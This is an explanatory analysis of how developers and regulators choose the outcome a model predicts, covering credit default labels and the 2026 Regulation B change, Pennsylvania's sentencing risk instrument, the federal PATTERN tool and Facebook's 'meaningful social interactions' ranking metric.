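The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It still covers other machine learning models, including those trained to predict default. If a bank uses a language model to suggest the label or write the training code, the guidance covers the resulting default model but not the language model, which the bank's own governance should cover. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said that it and the other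 regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. It also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

Both versions are mainly about harm to the bank. The old one defines model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", which the new one narrows to "adverse financial consequences". If a lender wrongly rejects an applicant with irregular pay, the applicant has to look elsewhere for protection, mainly to credit discrimination law.

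### The effects test and less discriminatory alternatives

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and religion. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group even if nobody intended the harm (disparate impact). The official commentary allowed such a practice if it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably achieve as well by "means that are less disparate in their impact".

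That last condition gave lenders a legal reason to compare targets. Suppose most of the customers with irregular pay in the example belong to one ethnic group. The 30-day model would lead the lender to reject more of them. The lender could answer that it needs to limit defaults, but a challenger could point out that the 90-day label serves that need at least as well and treats the groups more equally. A careful lender would therefore test both labels before choosing. The commentary also stated that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged under the effects test.

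A lender looking for a less discriminatory alternative should try other models as well as other targets, because improving the model can produce one even when the target stays the same. *Credit Scores* compares a widely used score with a machine learning model that predicts the same 90-day outcome from credit report data. The new model's AUC was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the score. The paper estimates that the conventional score put 41% of people in a risk category that didn't match their actual chance of default, and that a better model would generally improve the standing of young and low-income borrowers, and in most cases minority borrowers.

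### What the change to Regulation B removed

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted the effects test from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), makes a neutral practice unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. "Proxy" here means a stand-in for race or sex, rather than for the lender's goal.

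The CFPB's reading of the Act matters a great deal for the choice of target, because developers seldom choose a label in order to exclude anyone. They might define default as 30 days past due because they want more data by the end of the quarter. Under the CFPB's reading, the Act doesn't prohibit that choice, even if many people in one ethnic group lose loans as a result and a better label is available.

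The CFPB's legal argument is mostly about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it compares with that of the Fair Housing Act. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent someone a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race and similar characteristics. The Supreme Court took "otherwise make unavailable" to cover the consequences of a practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, which the CFPB interprets as a ban on intentional discrimination.

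Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the same phrase when it set out the effects test for employment in 1971, three years before Congress passed the credit law. They also cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. And they note that punitive damages under the Act depend partly on the extent to which a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that this wording could refer to different degrees of intent. It accepts that the legislative history supports the effects test but gives that history less weight than the Act's text.

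The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts found that it does, and two more assumed so without deciding. One of the first two decisions was later vacated on other grounds.

The CFPB worries that the effects test pushes lenders to take race into account when they set policies, and discourages new methods that might expand credit. The worry has some force when a lender compares targets, because the lender has to estimate applicants' race or ethnicity to see whether the 90-day label is fairer. If the lender then picks that label because it narrows the gap, someone may argue that race influenced the decision. Critics responded that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders considering protected characteristics to avoid liability, and that intent is especially hard to prove when an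 automated model makes the decision.

In the invented example, the lender has a good reason, unrelated to race, to switch to the 90-day label, which is closer to its goal. But it might never discover this without comparing the groups. A few commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating the makeup of their applicant pools to check compliance. The CFPB declined to add this to the rule, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

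Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, but the CFPB adopted it unchanged. On May 27, 2026, two advocacy groups and two companies sued to overturn the rule. The companies are BLDS, which does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and SolasAI, which develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by NCLC, a consumer law organization that opposes the change.

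### What other laws still require

Mortgage lenders still have to consider disparate impact, because the Supreme Court has upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC argues that repeal would not remove the right to sue under the Act itself.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, whether disparate impact is unlawful depends on the state. New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact in December 2025. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The law firm Steptoe concludes that the federal change shifts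 the legal risk to state enforcement and private lawsuits.

A national lender may find it simpler to keep testing alternatives everywhere than to maintain a different model for each state. One commenter on the federal rule therefore expected banks' compliance programs to change very little. A lender that makes only car loans in a state without such a law has much less reason to test alternatives.

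### Whether lenders have changed their targets

The EU guidelines are one public example of a regulator changing the target for many banks at once. More than four years after the guidelines appeared, banks whose models used a different definition of default had to change them to match.

We know of no named lender that has publicly described voluntarily replacing its target, though lenders may do so without disclosing it. Credit scoring models are proprietary, and *Credit Scores* notes that US law requires companies to reveal the four most important factors behind a score but not how well the score performs. A bank that moved from a 30-day to a 90-day label would normally record the change in its model documentation, which validators, auditors and examiners could read but rejected applicants could not.

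## Setting the predicted outcome by law and public hearing in criminal justice

Between 2015 and 2019, a Pennsylvania state commission published five drafts of a sentencing tool. Anyone in the state could read how it proposed to define reoffending and go to a courthouse to object, whereas rejected loan applicants can't read a bank's model documentation. The commission changed the predicted outcome before any judge used the tool. The US Justice Department also took public comments on PATTERN, a tool that affects how early people leave federal prison, but kept the outcome it had first chosen. In both cases, a legislature set the goal and left officials to choose the outcome to predict.

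### What each outcome counts

Nobody records every crime, so developers have to choose among the events that police, prosecutors, courts and prisons write down.

| Outcome | What it counts that other outcomes may leave out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | People whom prosecutors never charge | Crimes that nobody reports or solves |
| Charge | Cases that end in dismissal or acquittal | Arrests that prosecutors decline to pursue |
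| Conviction | Guilty pleas by people who never appear to be a danger to anyone, or who did nothing | Crimes that prosecutors can't prove |
| Return to custody | Technical violations, such as skipping a meeting with a parole officer | New crimes that lead to a fine or probation |
| Missed court date | People who forgot, fell ill or had no transport | People who attend but commit new crimes |
| Flight | People who hide or leave to avoid the case | Little in principle, but courts seldom record it separately |

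A conviction may seem much closer to an actual crime than an arrest, because a court has looked at the evidence. But a conviction normally starts with an arrest. Leaving aside wrongful convictions,

P(conviction) = P(crime) × P(arrest | crime) × P(conviction | arrest, crime).

The judge wants to know how likely a person is to commit a crime, but a model trained on convictions predicts how likely the person is to commit a crime, be arrested for it and be convicted. Suppose 1,000 people return from prison to each of two neighborhoods, and 300 in each commit a crime. Police arrest 40% of the offenders in the first neighborhood and 60% in the second, where they have more patrols, so there are 120 arrests in the first and 180 in the second. If courts convict 70% of those arrested in both places, there are 84 convictions in the first and 126 in the second. The second neighborhood looks 50% more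 dangerous whether the model predicts arrest or conviction.

Switching to convictions would help if police in the second neighborhood also arrested many innocent people and the courts let them go. It still wouldn't count the offenders in the first neighborhood whom police never caught.

### Whether violent arrests are a safer target

Some developers predict only arrests for violent crimes, on the theory that they reflect offending more accurately than arrests for minor crimes. In 2021, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this theory using police reports of violent offenses in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. The reports came from a national system that records the offender's race, where known, and whether police made an arrest, so the researchers could compare the chance of arrest for Black and White offenders in incidents known to police.

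The study found no consistent racial gap. The gap's size and direction depended on the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates varied widely between places and types of offense. A developer therefore can't correct violent-arrest labels with a single nationwide adjustment for race. The study also gives little support to the assumption that arrests always overstate violent offending by Black people relative to White people. It doesn't settle the question for other crimes, such as drug offenses, which often have no victim who calls the police, so arrests depend more on where officers look. Even for violence, the data leave out unreported crimes.

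### A missed court date is not always flight

Before trial, a US judge may detain a defendant or set bail partly to prevent flight. Pretrial tools usually predict whether the defendant will miss a court date, because courts record attendance.

The law professor Lauryn Gouldin argued in 2018 that this target combines people who need different treatment. Some flee the area, and others stay nearby but deliberately avoid the court. A third group misses a court date because they forget, are ill, have to work or lack a ride, and they often come back without much effort by the police. A text message reminder may be enough for someone who forgot, but it would not stop someone who plans to flee.

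Suppose 100 defendants miss a court date, but only 5 have fled. A model could predict all 100 absences correctly, but a judge who read its score as "flight risk" would be wrong about 95 people and might jail some who only needed a reminder. Koepke's *Amicus brief on risk assessment instruments in Pennsylvania* made a related argument, urging the state's supreme court not to order a pretrial tool for Philadelphia because such tools don't serve the purposes of pretrial decisions.

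A better target would require more detailed records. A clerk could note whether a defendant who missed court came back voluntarily within a few weeks or the police found them in another state. Until courts collect this information, a developer can call the outcome "missed court date" and leave the word "flight" out of the report given to the judge.

### Pennsylvania's mandate

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk assessment instrument. The aims were fairer sentences and fewer people in state prisons, according to WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019). The law allowed courts to use the instrument to evaluate the risk that a person would "reoffend and be a threat to public safety". It did not specify which recorded event counts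 as reoffending, or how long after release to look for it.

The law required the Commission to publish each draft in the *Pennsylvania Bulletin* and hold hearings 30 to 60 days later. Prosecutors, police, public defenders, prison wardens, law professors and any other interested person could testify. An adopted version would take effect 90 days after publication unless the legislature rejected it.

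The Commission published its first draft in April 2015 and held three hearings on it. Four more drafts followed, with five hearings on the second, three on the third, five on the fourth and three on the fifth. The total of 19 hearings matches the count in The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania’s Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* (2020).

### From arrests to convictions

The Commission's published drafts show that it changed both the inputs, from past arrests to past convictions, and the target, from a new arrest to a new conviction, at different times. Accounts of the case often mention the move from arrests to convictions, which could mean either change or both.

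| Draft | Criminal record used as an input | Predicted outcome within three years |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Arrests | Arrest |
| April 2018 | Convictions | Arrest, or return to state prison for a technical violation |
| November 2018 | Convictions | Arrest that leads to a conviction |
| July 2019 | Convictions | Arrest that leads to a conviction; technical violations excluded |

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) is the least explicit of these. The Commission wrote that its "risk scales and recidivism rates" both used arrests. The scales give points for a person's characteristics and record, and the rates show how many people with each score reoffended, so arrests were apparently both an input and the predicted outcome. The Commission already planned to remove arrests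 that a lower court had dismissed.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) changed the inputs from the year before but kept the same target. It gave a person points for prior convictions, but it still counted a new arrest as reoffending, even if prosecutors dropped the case. It also counted a return to state prison for breaking a rule of release. Anyone who heard that spring that the Commission had "switched to convictions" could easily have thought the target had changed too.

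The target changed in the next draft. WITF reported from a hearing in December 2018 that the tool now predicted whether someone would be arrested and convicted. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) kept that definition. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), the Commission changed the target in response to testimony that arrest is a poor measure of crime and reflects racial profiling by police.

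The final definition, in the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, covers a rearrest in Pennsylvania for any felony or misdemeanor, "resulting in a conviction", within three years of release or of a sentence served in the community. The three years appear to apply to the arrest, so someone arrested in month 35 and convicted in month 40 would count. Arrests in other states and federal charges don't count. In these rules, "conviction" also includes people who enter certain diversion programs, some of whom never receive a guilty verdict. The 2019 draft counted three such programs, but the final rule names only two.

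### Dropping the prediction of violence

The 2017 and 2018 drafts were closer to the legislature's wording in one respect. The legislature had mentioned threats to public safety, and the April 2018 draft had a separate scale for crimes against a person, such as assault. The Commission removed that scale in 2019.

By then a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University had reviewed the instrument at the Commission's request. They recommended abandoning this scale because it was too inaccurate, and the Commission agreed. Crimes against a person are rare, so most people the scale labeled high risk never committed one.

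The change of target may have made this problem worse. The Commission put the average rate of reoffending against a person at 11% in April 2018, counting arrests, and at slightly less than 5% in July 2019. It didn't explain the fall, but requiring a conviction would probably lower the rate, and predictions of rarer outcomes tend to include more false alarms.

Dropping the scale was reasonable, because a false label of "violent" could seriously harm a defendant. But it left the instrument with one target, in which a misdemeanor theft counts as much as a shooting. The Commission ended up with an outcome that was easier to predict and further from the stated goal, as did the students who used software to choose a target in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

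### Arguments about accuracy

Much of the public debate was about how often the instrument was right. In a sample of 45,852 people, the Commission compared those with low and high scores:

| | Not reconvicted | Reconvicted |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 19,431 | 3,507 |
| High score | 10,967 | 11,947 |

Of the people with high scores, 52% were reconvicted. The Reverend Greg Holston, who led an interfaith group called POWER, told the December hearing "That's a coin flip", according to WITF. The comparison is a little unfair, because labeling people "high risk" at random would have been correct only 34% of the time, the reconviction rate for the whole sample.

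The Commission's director, Mark Bergstrom, defended the instrument's accuracy. Vogt (2020) reported in *Coin Toss* that it was right about 66% of the time, which Bergstrom considered good for the field, and added that a coin would be right half the time. But predicting that nobody would be reconvicted would also have been right about 66% of the time in this sample. The table does show that the score separates people into groups with quite different reconviction rates, 15% and 52%, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

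Both sides measured accuracy against convictions, so neither calculation could show whether convictions were a good measure of crime. The Commission's check for racial bias had the same limitation, as did the calibration check on medical costs. The Commission found that accuracy was similar across races and that the instrument slightly underestimated the risk for Black defendants, who were reconvicted somewhat more often than their scores predicted. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than White ones, this could happen even when the scores overestimate how many Black defendants commit new crimes.

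### What objectors won and lost

Pruss counts more than 100 pieces of testimony between 2017 and 2019, nearly all of them negative. Objectors persuaded the Commission to change the target and to stop using the defendant's county as an input. Black Pennsylvanians are concentrated in Philadelphia and Allegheny County, where there are more police, and many commenters saw county as a proxy for race.

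They also won changes to how judges would see the result. Under the 2018 proposal, judges would have received a summary with the person's risk category. The Pennsylvania Bar Association voted unanimously to oppose the instrument, but suggested that judges didn't need to see the score if the aim was to get them more information. The Commission accepted this, and the final form carries a note recommending "additional information" for people at either end of the scale, without revealing which end. The Commission also raised the score needed for the high-risk group from 10 to 12, which cut the group from about 16% of defendants to less than 5%.

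The ACLU of Pennsylvania told its members that these changes had made the tool much less harmful. The group was also pleased that the Commission had dropped a plan to send people with high or low scores to county probation officers for a second risk assessment.

The Commission kept criminal history as a factor, although critics said that using it discriminated against minorities because police target them disproportionately, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). It also kept gender, although the ACLU argued that giving men an extra point was unconstitutional. The Commission answered that without gender, the share of women in the low-risk group would fall from 30.5% to 17.3%, and the share in the high-risk group would rise from 7.9% to 14%. Probation departments had warned about extra work but received no extra money.

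Objectors also failed to stop the tool itself, which was the main goal for many of them. The Commission approved it by 7 votes to 2 in September 2019, WITF reported. A week later, legislators in the Pennsylvania General Assembly introduced *HB1799* (2019), which would have repealed the mandate. The mandate was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

### What judges did with it

Courts began using the instrument on July 1, 2020. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties about it and found that almost all ignored it. Only two said they regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case in which it had changed what they did. One judge did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview.

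Under the note on the form, the judge should consider ordering a presentence report, which describes the defendant's background. Most judges had habits about when to order one, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful because they could get the same information by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep somebody in jail for eight more weeks on the basis of a computer program.

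The sample was small, as only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to participate. Pruss also discloses taking part in campaigns against such technology. But the judges who participated probably knew more about the tool than their colleagues did, and the Commission's own early analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports and no effect on sentencing.

The concessions partly explain this. Pruss argues that by removing the most disputed parts, the Commission produced a tool that opponents could tolerate but judges had no use for. Because judges weren't acting on predictions of either arrest or conviction, the better target made little practical difference, and we can't tell from Pennsylvania whether a conviction target leads to fairer sentences than an arrest target.

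The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Reports and Publications* now lists a revalidation, or new check, of the instrument's predictions. The law requires such a check every year for federal prisons.

### PATTERN and the First Step Act

The First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, gave the attorney general 210 days to create a system that would classify every federal prisoner's risk of recidivism as minimum, low, medium or high. Prisoners who complete approved programs can earn credits toward earlier release or a move to home confinement, and those classified as minimum or low risk can earn credits faster and use them more easily.

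The Act fixed the four categories, the deadline and the uses of the score, but left the Justice Department to define recidivism for the tool. The department called the tool PATTERN and gave it two targets. General recidivism means any new arrest, or a return to federal prison, within three years of release. Violent recidivism means an arrest for a suspected violent offense in the same period. The general target can therefore count a return to prison for breaking a rule of supervision, an outcome Pennsylvania had just decided to exclude.

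The department published PATTERN in July 2019 and heard comments that autumn. Civil rights groups objected to counting arrests and technical violations. In January 2020 the department announced a revised version that no longer used a prisoner's age at first conviction or whether they had surrendered voluntarily. Commenters had influenced the inputs, but the department kept the same two targets.

Reviewers later found errors in how the tool scored people. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 prisoners had ended up in the wrong risk category. The department introduced version 1.3 that year to correct the scoring errors. A review the department published in December 2021 had also found that the general score overestimated rearrests among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with White prisoners.

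### What the yearly reviews check

The First Step Act requires the attorney general to validate the system statistically each year and publish the result. The review must compare recidivism rates among people in the same category to look for unwarranted differences between demographic groups. It must also check that the system relies on factors that prisoners can change. These requirements do not include reviewing whether an arrest is the right outcome to predict.

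The reviews for 2021, 2022 and 2023 accordingly tested PATTERN against the department's two definitions. They exposed scoring errors and racial differences that might otherwise have lasted for years. But a yearly review that tests a tool only against its existing definitions can repeat any mistake in them every year. A bank's validators face the same limit when they compare predicted defaults with recorded ones.

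More recent statistical work has focused on making the scores equally well calibrated for each racial group. In one version, this lowers PATTERN's overall AUC only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.77. The adjusted scores match each group's rearrest rate more closely, so if police are quicker to rearrest people in one group for the same behavior, the scores will also reflect that difference more closely.

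The department could test its choice of target without many new tools or procedures. It could train one model on new arrests and another on new convictions, set both to put the same number of people in the minimum and low categories, and see which people change category. Obermeyer and colleagues applied this label test to hospitals. Criminal records often show an arrest but not how the case ended, which is a fair reason to prefer arrests for routine monitoring. A sample with complete records would still be enough for the comparison.

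### Whether a flawed outcome beats a judge's guess

Defenders of these tools argue that judges already predict reoffending, usually without defining it in writing. A long arrest record may influence a judge even without a tool. The Pennsylvania Commission cited research finding that judges tend to overestimate risk, and that combining professional judgment with statistical data is more accurate than using either alone. On this view, even a crude target is an improvement, because it is the same for everyone and critics can examine it. One judge Pruss interviewed said that nobody can remove every bias from a tool, but "it's better than individuals".

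An overestimate of risk can keep someone in prison who could have been released safely, and a published score might correct that error. Critics in Pennsylvania could attack the use of arrests only because the Commission had put it in writing.

Researchers usually measure accuracy against the same recorded outcomes that the tool predicts. A judge may know that police in one neighborhood arrest people for things they ignore elsewhere, and may discount those arrests. If the test counts arrests, this judge will look less accurate than the tool, even if the judge is better at predicting crime. The comparison is fairest when the record is nearly complete, and least reliable for offenses that police discover mainly by looking for them.

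Judges also don't apply scores evenly. Pruss cites a study of Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones, and another of Virginia, where judges using a tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Discretion can also help defendants, as in Virginia, where following the tool strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often departed from it. The relevant comparison is therefore between judges with the tool and judges without it, and in Pennsylvania they hardly differed.

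Some objections concern the goal of predicting future crime and would remain even if the target and the predictions were perfect. The Regulatory Review, for example, points out that Pennsylvania's sentencing system is mainly concerned with what a person deserves for a crime already committed.

The defenders' case is strongest when a score can only help the person, for instance by identifying prisoners for release who would otherwise stay in prison. If the target exaggerates someone's risk, that person loses a chance of release but is no worse off than before. The defenders' case is much weaker when a high score can lengthen a sentence. The Pennsylvania Commission explicitly rejected that use, but it could not directly control what a judge would infer from the note on the form.

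### What the hearings could not change

Pennsylvania's procedure corrected the target before it affected any defendant's sentence. Nineteen months passed between the draft that used arrests throughout and the one that predicted convictions. The hospitals in the earlier sections found out about their targets only after the software was running.

The process took ten years, however. The Commission built the scales from data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, so the newest case was about 14 years old when courts started using the instrument. Policing and sentencing may have changed a lot in that time.

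Public hearings also gave people more influence over the details of the instrument than over whether there should be one. Commission staff told Pruss that the law required them to produce an instrument, although there had been no public support for one from the start. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) recommends that policymakers engage seriously with public input, but only the legislature could have granted the most common request, which was to have no instrument.

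The choice of outcome was limited to what the courts and prisons had recorded. Witnesses could argue for convictions over arrests because the state's databases contained both. A survey asking people what crimes they had committed or suffered would have given an outside check on these records, but it would have cost money and taken years.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing could have made an easier check by using the records it already held to publish two versions of each draft, one predicting arrests and one predicting convictions, with the number of Black and White defendants in each risk group. Witnesses would then have known how much the change they were asking for would achieve. The Commission lists separate studies of removing age, gender or county from the inputs, but no title on the list refers to a comparison of outcomes.

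## Setting what a recommender optimizes

A company that runs a recommender, the software that picks which posts or videos each user sees, can usually set the target itself and change it whenever it likes. Facebook chose a new main metric for its News Feed in a little over a month at the end of 2017, without publishing a draft or holding a hearing, whereas Pennsylvania took about ten years to settle what its sentencing tool would predict. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's choice comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Lawsuits have since added evidence about Instagram, YouTube and TikTok.

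### From predictions to one score

The video app TikTok, like X, ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. In 2021, Ben Smith of The New York Times described its formula from an internal document:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(play time) × V(play time) + P(play) × V(play),

where E(play time) is how long the software expects the user to watch, and each V is a weight that TikTok assigns. The document gave the ultimate goal as more daily users, which TikTok pursued through time spent and retention (whether people come back).

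Facebook tried to look beyond likes and comments well before 2018. Yu and Tas announced in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) that the News Feed would also consider how long a person looked at a post, because people often read posts about serious events without wanting to like them. Someone might spend ten seconds on a post only because of a slow connection, so Facebook looked for posts on which a person spent much more time than on most others in their feed.

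A year later, Facebook added people's stated opinions to its feed ranking. It was asking tens of thousands of users a day to rate posts from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them. Zhang and Chen explained in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that the feed would now combine how likely a user was to act on a post with how likely they were to want to see it. So by 2018 the company could already ask users what they valued instead of inferring it from clicks.

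After computing a post's weighted sum, Facebook's software could cut the score in half if it judged the post harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, so halving the score was normally enough to push it far down the feed. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A few posts reached a billion, and halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed.

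### How an experiment decides whether a change ships

Engineers usually try a new weight first on a small, randomly chosen share of users, which is called an A/B test. If those users then differ from the rest by more than chance would explain, the new ranking is the likely cause, because the groups were assigned at random.

Suppose a company gives points for each user's interactions, and that users average 40 points a day with a standard deviation of 100. With a million users in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

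√(100²/1,000,000 + 100²/1,000,000) ≈ 0.14 points.

The company can therefore detect a gain of 0.4 points, or 1%, fairly easily. Suppose it also asks 5,000 people in each group to rate their feed from one to five stars, and these ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.024 stars, so a real fall from 3.60 to 3.58 would be indistinguishable from chance variation. The people deciding whether to launch would see a clear gain in interactions and no clear change in satisfaction, even though users liked their feeds slightly less.

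Managers make the final decision, using the test results as evidence. They choose the main metric beforehand, often with a few others that must not fall, and they can reject a change that tested well or accept one that tested badly. They can also give the test results more weight than their own staff's concerns. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well with users, even though some expert testers had doubts about it, and then had to withdraw it.

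An A/B test also misses changes that only happen once everyone has the new ranking. If 1% of users are in the test, a newspaper or political party has no reason to write its posts differently. After the launch, its whole audience sees the new ranking, and posts that suit the formula reach more people. According to a Facebook spokeswoman cited in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company tested its 2018 metric three times before launch, at different strengths. Tests on a subset of users couldn't have shown how publishers would adapt.

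Users' habits can also shift slowly. In slides from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee wrote that the evidence for ranking was "extensive, and nearly universal", since people used the site less as soon as the company switched ranking off. The employee also argued that because a distant acquaintance's posts would rarely appear under ranking, people had almost no reason not to add that person as a friend, and that this discouraged people from sharing anything personal. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, note that colleagues disagreed in the comments. A test lasting a few weeks couldn't settle the argument, because people take years to build a list of friends.

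### Two reasons for the 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product managers would focus on helping people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for well-being than talking to people. He also said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, wrote that the feed would favor posts that started conversations and warned publishers that they might lose traffic.

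Facebook also had a business reason, which it publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz quote a data scientist who wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams had concluded that professional video probably contributed to the decline.

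The two reasons are compatible. One employee gave both in a training video, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would leave an app that was bad for them. But to check whether well-being has improved, the company has to ask people how they feel, whereas it only has to count comments to check whether a fall in comments has reversed.

### What the points rewarded

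In November 2017, Facebook's News Feed team decided to use a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and wanted weights for it before the end of the year. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction.

The team also examined experiments in which some people's posts had received a few extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts each kind of feedback led them to write. This is a sensible way to learn what keeps people posting, but it doesn't measure how much a comment means to anyone. Many survey respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a "significant" reshare received the top weight.

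For the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point, and a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. It counted as significant if it had at least five distinct words or similar units of text, and a message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz report that a reply accepting an event invitation was worth 30 points, but Metz reports 15.

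A post with 100 likes therefore scored 100. One with only 10 likes and 8 significant comments scored

10 × 1 + 8 × 30 = 250.

Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If only strangers responded to the second post, its score fell to 75. The multipliers served the stated aim of connecting friends. But the points didn't depend on what anyone wrote, so eight friends insulting each other under a post about immigration earned it as many points as eight friends offering advice earned a post about a new baby.

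Staff added up the same points for actual interactions to measure whether a change had worked, and the feed used them to rank posts by the interactions it predicted. One part of the ranking, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. This could spread a post well beyond the original poster's friends.

### What users, publishers and parties noticed

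By the company's measures, the change mostly worked. It slowed the fall in comments, and tests in August 2018 found that it generally increased the number of people using Facebook each day. One memo reported that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites an internal research note from November 2019 that recorded more time spent looking at the News Feed. The two findings may cover different periods or different parts of the site.

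The results also varied by country. In April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was showing more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that raising MSI no longer led people to visit more often.

The first clear sign of lower quality came in the summer of 2018, when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while the company's posts about animals and self-care did poorly.

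Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when people had left more negative comments, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. That supports the complaint, although stories that would have been popular anyway may also attract more negative comments.

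Political parties gave similar accounts. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party estimated the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the increase. Parties also have a reason to blame Facebook for a choice they made themselves. Still, several parties in different countries described the same incentive, and a formula that gives an angry comment 30 points creates that incentive.

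Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Facebook's own researchers had made a narrower charge than the one he answered. They had written that the metric rewarded negative posts, which could be true even if politics was already becoming more divided.

### Zuckerberg's condition

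In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others on the integrity team, which worked to improve the quality of content, focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing it for posts about health and civic matters, such as elections, cut the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020.

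The team then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, told colleagues in April 2020 that he was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition meant that changes to the target were evaluated by the old target. Downstream MSI was in the ranking because it was expected to produce more comments and reshares, so removing it would probably lower MSI even if users and society were better off. The removal could be approved only if downstream MSI had not been having its expected effect. Pennsylvania's objectors, by contrast, didn't have to show that a tool trained on convictions would still predict arrests.

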